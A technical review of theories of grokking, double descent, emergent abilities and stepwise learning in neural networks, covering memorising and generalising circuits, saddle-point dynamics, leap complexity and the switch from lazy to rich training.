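Varma and colleagues compared the parameter norm needed for memorising and generalising, using transformers trained on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so that these relied on the general rule. The norm needed to reach a given logit grew with dataset size for the memorising networks but not for the generalising ones. It varied considerably between runs, however, and the most efficient memorising networks could need less norm than generalising ones.

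If the memorising circuit is more efficient than the generalising one on small enough datasets, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As predicted, this "ungrokking" happened at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Close to the critical size, a network might end up with both circuits. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six finished with intermediate test accuracy, including one that levelled off at 83%. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it, since for large n only one circuit survives.

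Ungrokking is strong evidence for the competition account, because Varma and colleagues predicted it and then produced it by changing only the amount of data. The account also predicts where grokking should not occur. It might explain why networks never learned x³ + xy² + y from 95% of the table. If implementing the rule requires a large parameter norm, even the whole table may be smaller than the critical dataset size.

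But the critical size depends on the network's starting point. Networks that had already generalised kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. This suggests that the relative efficiency of the two circuits does not alone decide the outcome, and Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". They also leave open why generalising circuits form slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. For grokking without weight decay, they can only suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own.

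The argument about efficiency does not carry over to shortcuts. If a hospital's metal token predicts the label in all the training data, a network that relies on the token does not need larger weights to fit another scan from the same hospital. More data of the same kind would therefore not make the shortcut less efficient, and there would be no critical dataset size at which the network abandons it.

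### What the circuits are in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the generalising circuit computes. They took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. The network adds numbers by adding rotations, much as 9 o'clock plus five hours gives 2 o'clock, but it uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On the clock with frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It then combines the angles for a and b with the standard identities, such as

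cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the logit for each possible answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

This network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would not be reliable. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. That wrong answer has a negative cosine at some of the other frequencies, so if all five count equally, its cosines add up to only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies by deleting parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

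Knowing the algorithm allowed them to track the circuit during training, and they found that a gradual change inside the network produced the sudden jump in test accuracy. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the algorithm's five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the generalising circuit forms. Excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorising. The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). Over the next 8,000 epochs, test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of its memorising circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell while the generalising circuit formed, and fell faster during this last stage.

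Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, also found gradual improvement before the jump, using measures that don't require knowing the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had to know the algorithm to define their measures, and they got the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have used these measures to forecast the jump. Such measures typically have this limitation, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

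Researchers know much less about the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues define its output as whatever remains after subtracting the rotation algorithm's output, and they say they do not understand how memorisation works. Memorisation and generalisation can also overlap. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers on a string-alignment task and attached four random bits to each answer, which a network can learn only by memorising. With larger datasets, the networks got the long rule-based part of the answer right before the random bits, so they were already generalising while memorisation was incomplete.

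### From training time to model size

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had earlier proposed a looser theory, in which a network learns several patterns at different speeds. At time t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−a_i(t − b_i)))

where γ_i is the share of examples it can eventually handle, a_i is its learning speed and b_i is the time at which it grows fastest. Each pattern also has its own success rate on new data. Davies and colleagues use three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalises, a somewhat slower pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalises well and that training eventually prefers. In modular division, for instance, networks quickly learn that zero divided by anything is zero. Changing only how many examples the heuristic and the slow pattern can handle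 turns a grokking curve into double descent.

This is weak evidence for a common cause, because each pattern has four adjustable parameters and the model assumes that the slow pattern prevails. Different learning speeds also don't explain every case of double descent. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with about 30% of the labels wrong. In their largest network, the test loss started to fall again after the network had fitted the wrong labels. The network still fitted those labels at the end of training, so generalisation improved without any clean-up of what it had memorised.

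Davies and colleagues also predicted that making a model larger would have similar effects to training it for longer. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol inside it. After 400,000 steps, narrower networks had fitted the training data without generalising, while wider ones had also generalised. Generalisation therefore appeared as width increased, much as it appears with longer training in grokking.

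Huang and colleagues combined this idea with the critical dataset size in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. On addition modulo 113, networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, and networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more random answers. The critical dataset size therefore falls with width while memorisation capacity rises, and the two curves divide the combinations of dataset size and width into four regimes.

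| Regime | Amount of training data | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | Memorises part of the data, then improves on training and test data together | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Within its capacity, but below the critical size | Memorises everything and does not generalise | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Memorises everything, then partly generalises | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
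| Grokking | Above the critical size and within its capacity | Memorises everything, then generalises fully | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

("Ungrokking" here includes networks that never generalised in the first place.)

Double descent follows if networks pass through the second regime as they grow. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy first rose with width, then dropped to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or more examples, there was no dip. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size and so deepen the dip. They tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113, which is no harder to memorise than a + b because swapping a and b doesn't change the answer. With 3,000 examples, accuracy at width 24 fell to zero on the harder task but not on plain addition. This is a real prediction about double descent, but Huang and colleagues observed the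 fall in critical size with width and did not derive it. They inferred which circuit dominated from test accuracy, without measuring how much norm each circuit needs at each width.

### Capacity or speed

Contrary to this map, Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that a network large enough to memorise its training data does not necessarily grok. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the modular division table. Small networks generalised with no delay even when they had ample capacity to memorise the data.

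Song and Ye explain this by comparing two speeds. They measured how long a network of a given size takes to learn division, and how long it takes to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. With f for the fraction of the network's capacity that the random data fills, the memorising time in epochs was approximately

T_mem ≈ 12 e^(11.1 f)

A network takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that fills a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 epochs if the data fills half. In a larger network, the same data fills a smaller fraction of capacity, and the time needed to memorise falls faster than the time needed to generalise. Grokking should start at the network size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

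Across ten primes, the order of these crossing points almost exactly matched the order of the sizes at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). The actual sizes were about 32% smaller than predicted, and this gap changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating whenever the settings change. Song and Ye also extrapolated their curves to larger primes, where there is more data to memorise. They predicted that for primes above about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run. They found no such size at 193, 197 or 199, but still found some at 173, 181 and 191.

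These results support Varma and colleagues' requirement that the generalising circuit form more slowly than the memorising one, and suggest that this condition is met only above a certain model size. Other kinds of network can also fail to meet it. One generative model in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) learned the rule at around step 119,000 and began to memorise its training data only at around step 492,000. Larger models did both sooner. In the Pythia family of language models, however, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that larger models memorised new facts faster but were slower to generalise from them to related categories. A larger model therefore does not always behave like one that has trained for longer.

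### A memorisation task that delays addition

To connect their account to emergent abilities, Huang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, with 3,000 examples, and at the same time on a subtraction table with random answers, which the networks could only memorise. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. With both tasks, test accuracy on addition stayed close to zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition on its own, and then rose sharply.

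Huang and colleagues argue that no generalising circuit can produce the random answers, so the network must keep its memorising circuits, and only a network with plenty of spare capacity can build a separate circuit for addition. They compare this with language models, which must store a vast number of facts while learning general skills such as reasoning. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a solvable model of the same situation, in which some labels follow a rule and others are random. They also find that a network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and memorise the random labels.

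But a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain a factor of 1,570, which puts the threshold at roughly 100 million parameters. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network of that size could store nearly 80 million bits. Memorising even the largest training set, with 3,000 sums and 6,000 random answers, takes only about 61,000 bits. Doubling the random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 also made little difference to the network size at which addition appeared, although it should have mattered if storage were the limit.

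Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the tasks interfere with each other. They split part of each layer in two, so that one half processed only addition and the other only the random answers. Addition then appeared in much smaller networks. This shows that sharing weights with a memorisation task can delay an ability until networks are larger. The size of the effect is less certain, because it spans roughly the whole range of network sizes they tried, and for each size they reported the best of three runs, not the average.

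This experiment shows that an ability can appear suddenly in one artificial setting, but it doesn't show that abilities in language models appear suddenly for the same reason. Random answers are an extreme case, because learning one never helps predict another, while real facts often share patterns. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks.

Their four regimes also do not share one mechanism. In grokking, the weight norm falls as the network generalises, because the generalising circuit fits the training data with smaller weights. In progression, the norm rises. The network cannot memorise all its data, and learning the rule reduces the remaining training loss. Language models also have loss left to reduce, so they may be closer to progression. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that memorisation levels off near a model's capacity, and that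 with more data the model replaces details of individual examples with more general knowledge.

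## Stepwise learning through saddle points

A network can also go through abrupt learning, in which training loss plateaus and then suddenly falls. This can happen while the loss is still high, with no weight decay and nothing memorised. One family of theories attributes it to the way a network's layers multiply one another. While the weights are small, each layer weakens the signal that the other layers learn from. Once some weights have grown, the others grow faster. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle: the size of the weights in one layer sets how fast the weights in the other layers change. Because this feedback amplifies small differences between features, the network can finish learning one feature before it has visibly started on the next. The feedback is therefore a candidate cause of both simplicity bias and emergent abilities.

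### Why two layers learn in an S-shaped curve

The simplest network with this feedback is a diagonal linear network. It gives each input feature x its own pair of weights, a in one layer and b in the next, and adds up the products abx. Suppose the right answer is also a sum, in which each feature counts with a fixed target strength S. The features are independent and average zero, and v is the variance of a feature, which measures how much it varies across examples. Write p for the product ab. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

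da/dt = b v (S − p)

db/dt = a v (S − p)

Each rate contains the other weight, which is the feedback. The difference a² − b² never changes during training, so two positive weights that start equal stay equal. Their product then grows at the rate

dp/dt = a (db/dt) + b (da/dt) = 2v p (S − p)

Populations follow the same equation when they grow in proportion to their size until they reach a limit. Starting from p₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

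p(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/p₀ − 1) e^(−2Svt))

A one-layer model has a single weight θ in place of the product. It changes at the rate v(S − θ), which does not depend on how large the weight already is. Starting from zero, it follows

θ(t)/S = 1 − e^(−vt)

and this curve is steepest at the very beginning.

In this example, two features each have a target strength of 1, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. Both products start at 0.0001, so each weight starts at 0.01. A feature with variance v reaches half strength at t = ln(9,999)/(2v), which is about 4.6 for the first feature and 18.4 for the second. The table shows how much of each feature the two models have learned.

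| Time | Two layers, first feature | Two layers, second feature | One layer, first feature | One layer, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.1% | 99% | 68% |
| 5.7 | 90% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 76% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 92% |
| 18.4 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

When the two-layer network has learned 90% of the first feature, it has learned less than 1% of the second. By that time, the one-layer model has learned about three quarters of the second feature. The one-layer model is faster overall, so it may be fairer to compare them when each has learned 90% of the first feature. The one-layer model reaches that point at t = 2.3, when it has learned 44% of the second.

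Smaller starting weights make the change look more abrupt because they lengthen the plateau without changing how long the rise takes. The first feature takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% strength. If its product started at 10⁻⁸, it would take twice as long to reach half strength (9.2 units), but the rise would still take 2.2.

The order of learning depends on S times v, the correlation between a feature and the right answer, so a "simple" feature in this model is one that correlates strongly with the answer. The derivation uses no weight decay, which fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks go from simple to complex without it. Nam and colleagues show that the same curve holds for ordinary two-layer linear networks if the starting weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. These networks find the combinations of features that correlate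 most with the answer themselves.

### From one saddle point to the next

In the two-feature example, the loss starts at 0.625 and falls to 0.125 as the network learns the first feature. It stays close to that value for a while, then falls towards zero as the network learns the second. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. If a and b are both zero, both of their gradients are zero, because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. Raising both together would still reduce the loss. A network that starts exactly at the saddle point stays there, and one that starts nearby leaves slowly.

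*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to a wide class of networks. In the paper, a "unit" is the repeated building block of a layer, which is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small sliding filter) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer. A function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. In a linear network, a simple function has low rank, meaning that its output depends on few independent directions in the input. In a ReLU network, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, a simple function has few kinks.

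They first prove that the solutions of narrow networks reappear inside wide ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has trained until its gradient is zero, and the neuron's outgoing weight is 3. A network with two neurons computes the same function if both neurons have the original incoming weights and their outgoing weights are 2 and 1. Its gradients are equal or proportional to those of the narrow network, so they are also zero. For many kinds of unit, adding one whose weights are all zero also preserves the function and keeps the gradient at zero. One neuron usually can't fit the data, and two can do better, so under mild conditions the copied solution is a saddle point of the wider network.

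Zhang and colleagues then prove that paths connect these points. Two units with identical weights also have identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. If a unit with all-zero weights outputs zero, its weights stay at zero. The weight settings that meet such a condition form an invariant manifold, a surface that training never leaves once on it. On such a surface, a network with 50 units may behave exactly like a network with one. A carefully chosen nudge away from a one-unit saddle point puts the network on the surface for two units, and training then takes it to a two-unit solution.

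Real training starts from random weights, which lie on none of these surfaces. Something therefore has to bring the network close to one, and Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In linear networks the cause is the data. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially in every direction, at a rate s equal to the strength of the correlation between input and output in that direction. If the starting weights have size ε, then by the time the strongest direction has grown to a size of about 1, the others have reached at most about

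ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest rates. With ε at one millionth and s₂ half of s₁, this is 0.001, so almost all the weight lies in one direction and the network behaves as if it had a single unit. If s₂ is 90% of s₁, the figure is 0.25 and the steps blur into each other.

In linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in transformers, the random starting weights cause learning to happen in steps. Each attention head grows at a rate roughly equal to the square of its size. If two heads follow dw/dt = w² and start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second has only reached 0.0196 when the first reaches 1. One head grows far ahead of the rest because it started slightly larger, and the process repeats with the next head.

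Because the two causes differ, they lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations:

- Adding units hardly affected the speed of linear networks, but it shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because with more heads the largest starting values are closer together.
- Making all the correlations equally strong removed every plateau except the initial one in linear networks. In self-attention it only made the plateaus shorter.

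They also trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. The loss fell in two steps, and the plateau between them was longer for pairs of digits that are harder to distinguish. The correlation that governs this plateau in the linear network was 3.90 for telling 0 from 1 and 1.38 for telling 3 from 5.

These experiments pass the intervention test, since changing the proposed cause produces the predicted effect, but only for simplicity bias in the sense of using few units. The attention-head result suggests a possible link to emergent abilities, because a model with more heads makes more progress in the same training time, but the models in that simulation had only three directions to learn.

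This account is only partly proved. The theorems about copied solutions and invariant manifolds hold for many kinds of deep networks. The results about growth rates concern simplified equations for two-layer networks, and these equations are accurate only near a saddle point. Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that training then approaches the next saddle point and the process repeats. Mathematicians have proved the full sequence only for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of tiny starting weights.

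The argument also fails for some networks, such as those with tanh neurons, whose response levels off for large inputs. Their weights first line up along one direction, as in a linear network. But for tanh neurons this alignment does not correspond to an invariant manifold, so the theory makes no prediction after the first drop in loss.

### Many small jumps and a smooth total

Large language models appear to gain some abilities suddenly, yet their overall loss falls smoothly as they grow. Stepwise learning can account for both. Nam and colleagues credit the idea to Michaud and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that a smooth loss curve adds up the effects of many skills that a model learns abruptly, one after another. This requires the frequencies of the skills in the training data to follow a power law, so that a few skills are very common and most are rare.

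In 2024 Nam and other co-authors turned this proposal into a model that they could solve. It is a diagonal linear network whose input features are ready-made skills,

f(x) = Σ aₖ bₖ gₖ(x)

where gₖ(x) is the output of skill k. The growth law stays the same, with the frequency of a skill in place of the variance. If one skill is four times as rare as another, the network takes four times as long to learn it.

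Suppose the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k². The next table follows from the growth law, with times given as multiples of the time needed for the most common skill.

| Skill | Share of examples that need it | Time to half strength | Loss left once the network has learned this skill and all commoner ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100 | 5.8% |
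| 20 | 0.15% | 400 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 10,000 | 0.6% |

Each skill follows the S-shaped curve, but the tenth skill accounts for only 0.6% of the starting loss, so its jump would be too small to notice in the total. Neighbouring jumps also overlap, since skills 9 and 11 reach half strength at times 81 and 121. The total loss therefore falls along a smooth curve, roughly halving with four times as much training.

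Nam and these co-authors tested the 2024 model on a set of odd-or-even tasks known as sparse parity, some much more common than others. After calibration on the first skill alone, the model closely predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others. They report that this worked whether learning was measured against training time, the amount of data or the number of parameters. The number of parameters matters most for emergent abilities. A small network uses its limited parameters for the most frequent skills, so a rare skill appears only above a certain network size.

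The model doesn't explain how a network discovers a skill, because every skill is built in from the start. Nam and colleagues defend this by arguing that real networks learn skills at such different times that the skills hardly interfere with one another. The skills and their frequencies are known in the parity tasks, but researchers would have to work them out for a language model. The model fits poorly with the six tasks on which Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve before accuracy did. In the model, a single skill shows almost no progress before its jump, so these tasks may combine several skills, unless the metric alone created the jump in accuracy.

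### How long a plateau lasts

The growth law also suggests why deeper networks can stay on a plateau for much longer. If r layers start with small weights of size w, the gradient of each contains the other r − 1 as factors, so w grows at a rate proportional to w^(r−1). Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the resulting times hold for deep networks with smooth nonlinear neurons. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the time to leave the first saddle point is

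- 1/Γ if r = 1
- (1/Γ) log(1/ε) if r = 2
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) if r is 3 or more.

Γ measures how strongly the input correlates with the right answer. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the escape time with two small layers, but multiplies it by about 100 with three and by about 10,000 with four. The total number of layers affects only the constant in the formula. Rawal and DeWeese set that constant from a single run on handwritten digits, and the formula then predicted the escape times for other targets and starting scales, including on CIFAR-10 images.

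Their results also show that small starting weights alone do not guarantee that a network learns one feature at a time. A network with a single output number learns all the features that make up the target together as it leaves the first saddle point, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. Zhang and colleagues note something similar for linear networks. With a single output, one unit can express any linear rule, so the network has no further saddle points to visit after the first.

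The formula also requires Γ > 0, which rules out tasks such as parity. If bits take the values +1 and −1, the parity of three bits is their product, z₁z₂z₃, and no single bit correlates with it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a measure of difficulty for such cases, called leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of input bits and consider adding the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces, with the products ordered to make this number as small as possible.

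For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one bit to those before it. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4, because the network must find all four bits at once. For an input of d bits and a target with leap L, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

d^max(L − 1, 1)

With 100 input bits and constants ignored, this gives 100 steps for the first target and a million for the second. Adding z₁z₂ to the second target would reduce its number of steps to about 100, since the network could find two bits first and then the other two. Learning the easy parts of a task thus helps the network learn the harder ones. Kernel methods, which only reweight fixed features, cannot build on the easy parts in this way and need on the order of d⁴ examples for all three targets.

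Abbe and colleagues illustrated the conjecture with a two-layer network of 300 neurons and 100 input bits. The target was a sum of four products that brought in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, and the test error fell in four stages, with longer plateaus for larger leaps. They proved a narrower result, for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, where the layers are trained one after the other and an extra step keeps the weights bounded. The proof gives the total training time, but it gives the lengths of individual plateaus only if the leaps increase and the step size changes during training.

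Leap complexity does well on the absence test because researchers can calculate it from the target before training and predict which tasks will have no long plateau. It also separates two ideas of simplicity, how few bits a target multiplies together and how easy the target is to learn. Both four-bit targets above involve a product of four bits, but one is far easier to learn. However, the calculation requires independent inputs and an explicit formula for the target, and nobody has such a formula for answering questions in English.

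### What this means for shortcuts and grokking

Stepwise learning can lead to shortcut learning. Suppose a label is +1 or −1 and two features predict it perfectly in the training data. The shortcut equals the label, while the core feature equals half the label and so gives a weaker signal. In a diagonal linear network, each feature's product of weights starts at 0.0001, and both products grow at rates that depend on the same remaining error. By the time the shortcut's product has grown 10,000-fold, the core feature's has grown only 100-fold, to 0.01. The error is then almost zero, so learning stops with the shortcut supplying 99.5% of the output. If the shortcut failed on some training examples, the remaining error would let the network go on to learn the core feature.

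Grokking is harder to fit into these theories, which mostly describe training on unlimited data. The networks of Abbe and colleagues see a new example at every step, and Nam and colleagues average over the whole distribution of inputs. No gap can then open between training and test performance. Nam and colleagues point out that emergence differs from grokking because it involves no such gap. In the sparse parity runs of Truong and colleagues, networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, which looks more like the plateaus in these theories than like grokking.

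The weights also grow with each improvement, whereas in the norm-hierarchy theory the network improves as they shrink. In the two-feature example, the sum of the squared weights rises from 0.0004 to 2 when the network learns the first feature, and to 4 when it learns the second.

Nam and colleagues include grokking under the dynamical feedback principle, but they attribute it to a lack of feedback. If the starting weights are large relative to the target, or very unequal between layers, the network can fit its training data while its features barely change. The starting scale should therefore affect stepwise learning and grokking in opposite ways, and experiments support this. Smaller starting weights lengthened the plateaus in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, but removed the delay in grokking experiments by Liu and colleagues. One set of equations may well cover both, but the plateau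 in the training loss and the delay in generalization after that loss has vanished would be different results of those equations.

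## A late switch from fixed features to learned features

Another family of theories explains grokking by a change in how the network learns. At first the network fits the training data by reweighting its initial features, which barely change (kernel-like training, or the lazy regime). It generalises only after training has changed the features (feature learning, or the rich regime). On this view, the delay depends on how slowly the features change, and a network can grok without weight decay.

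### Why large weights keep features fixed

A model with one input x and two weights, u and v, computes (u² − v²)x. Both weights start at the same value, so the output starts at zero, and the target output is x. If the weights start at 100, training only has to raise u to about 100.0025 and lower v to about 99.9975. If they start at 0.1, u has to grow to about 1. The gradient of the output with respect to u is 2ux, so for a given x it grows by about 0.0025% in the first case and tenfold in the second.

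In a larger network, kernel-like training means that the output stays close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting weights. The gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features, and training only decides how much each one counts. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarity between examples. The similarity measure here is the neural tangent kernel,

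K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

A network with fixed features needs few examples to learn patterns that are strong in this kernel, and far more to learn weak ones.

### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, built a task poorly suited to the network's initial features. The target is the square of one fixed combination of D inputs, while the neurons of the two-layer network respond almost linearly. To generalize, the network needs on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only about D if it learns features. With 100 inputs, grokking should therefore be possible between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples.

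Under plain gradient descent, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function, then fell as its neurons lined up with the right combination of inputs. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without delay.

The match between the task and the initial features had a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues also trained a network using patterns from the initial kernel as labels. The network generalised immediately when the labels followed the strongest pattern, grokked on the 70th strongest and failed on the 100th.

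The third factor is the scale of the output. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant lets it fit the data with smaller weight changes, so the features change less. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, both on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. The starting weights stayed the same, so the initial weight norm is only one of several ways to control the delay. Kumar and colleagues argue that the large starting weights in Omnigrok caused grokking because they made training kernel-like.

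The weight norm also rose during training in the polynomial task and in modular addition without weight decay, so a falling norm can't be necessary for grokking. Weight decay can still speed up the change in features. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output constant from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it.

However, the transformer's loss departed from the fixed-feature approximation early in training, and the network still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the late switch is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the features changed slowly throughout training, with no abrupt switch, and the output layer favoured the training data until the features were good enough. The output-scale experiments therefore give stronger evidence for the importance of feature-learning speed than for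 two separate phases of training.

### When the switch comes

Kumar and colleagues did not derive how long the delay lasts. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, did so for training with weight decay. Their theorem covers smooth networks whose output grows by a factor c^L when all weights grow by a factor c. The weights start at α times a fixed vector, with an output of zero, and the theorem holds in the limit of large α and small λ. Until just before

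t = (1/λ) ln α

the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with the initial features. Just after this time, in classification, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin. The margin measures how clearly a network of a given weight norm gets its hardest training example right. In regression, the late phase leads instead towards the smallest weights that fit the data.

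For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes after 4.605/0.001, or about 4,605 time units. One time unit is 1/η training steps, so at a learning rate of η = 0.002, this is about 2.3 million steps.

The logarithm comes from weight decay, which shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times the starting vector while hardly changing their direction. In a two-layer network, the output depends on the square of the weights' size. At the start this square is 10,000, so changing the weights' direction by about one part in 10,000 can shift the output by 1. After 2,303 time units the square has fallen to 100, and the same shift takes a change of about one part in 100. By 4,605 units the square is 1, and the network can fit the data only by changing the weights' direction substantially, which changes its features.

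The switch is sharp only relative to the wait before it. Hu's *Toward Demystifying Grokking* puts the two phases at 0.999 and 1.001 times the predicted switch time, which would be 4,601 and 4,610 units here. But α = 100 is far from the limit that the theorem requires. The weights take about 1,000 units to shrink by a factor of e, so a switch within nine units is not realistic. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derives a switch near 2 ln(α)/λ for a related model. In that model too, the wait grows with α but the length of the switch does not.

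Lyu and colleagues also tested a regression task, completing a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The theory predicts that the model fills every blank with zero in the early phase. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its test loss fell only after about a million. With their settings (α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1), the formula gives about 230,000 steps, so it is only a rough guide at this scale.

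Without weight decay, the network trained on modular addition still generalised perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy no longer rose sharply. In this task, weight decay seems to explain why the change is sharp better than it explains why the change happens at all.

### The same logarithm with a different meaning

Lyu and colleagues' formula matches the one in Omnigrok, with α in place of the ratio of the starting norm to the critical norm. Truong and colleagues' norm-ratio law uses squared norms, which only doubles the logarithm. All three formulas give the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights by a given factor.

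The norm-ratio law and the theorem differ in how the network gets from memorising to generalising. In the norm-ratio law, the two solutions have different norms, and the network has to move from one to the other. In the theorem, the network keeps essentially the same classifier while its norm falls from α towards 1, and changes it only when the initial features no longer suffice. Lyu and colleagues point out that a network of this kind can represent the same classifier at any norm, so what it can represent does not explain why a particular norm should generalise well.

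The theorem also fills a gap in the norm-ratio derivation, because Lyu and colleagues prove that the loss gradient hardly affects how fast the weights shrink before the switch. Their proof holds only for large starting weights. Truong and colleagues describe the two results as complementary, with Lyu and colleagues establishing whether grokking occurs and their own law establishing how long it takes. However, the theorem also gives the time.

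### When the late phase makes things worse

Whether the switch helps depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a diagonal network, (u² − v²)x, which has a pair of weights, u and v, for each input. The network tends to rely on many inputs in the early phase and on few in the late phase.

In one task, each example had 100,000 inputs, but only three of them determined the label. When k of d inputs matter, the early solution needs on the order of kd examples under standard bounds, and the late one needs on the order of k² ln d. Ignoring constants, that is 300,000 examples for the early solution and about 104 for the late one. The network was trained on 256 examples and failed on new data until the switch, after which its test accuracy reached 100%.

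In the other task, the label depended on a random combination of all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes. The early solution suited this task, and the network reached 100% test accuracy from only 32 examples. With longer training, its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of chance. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". It counts against any theory in which smaller weights are better in general, since the late phase favours small weights in both tasks. The late-switch theory does well on the absence test, because we can predict from the structure of the data which phase should generalise better.

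### Imbalance between layers

The overall size of the weights is not the only thing that decides how much the features change. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied how the size is divided between layers. Their simplest model has one hidden neuron and computes a(w · x), where w is a list of input weights and a is the output weight. If both layers have the same learning rate, the difference

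δ = a² − ‖w‖²

stays constant, as in the diagonal networks described earlier, and the layer with smaller weights learns faster. If δ is strongly negative, a adjusts quickly and fits what it can with w pointing in its original direction. Then w slowly turns towards the right direction, over a time proportional to the size of δ.

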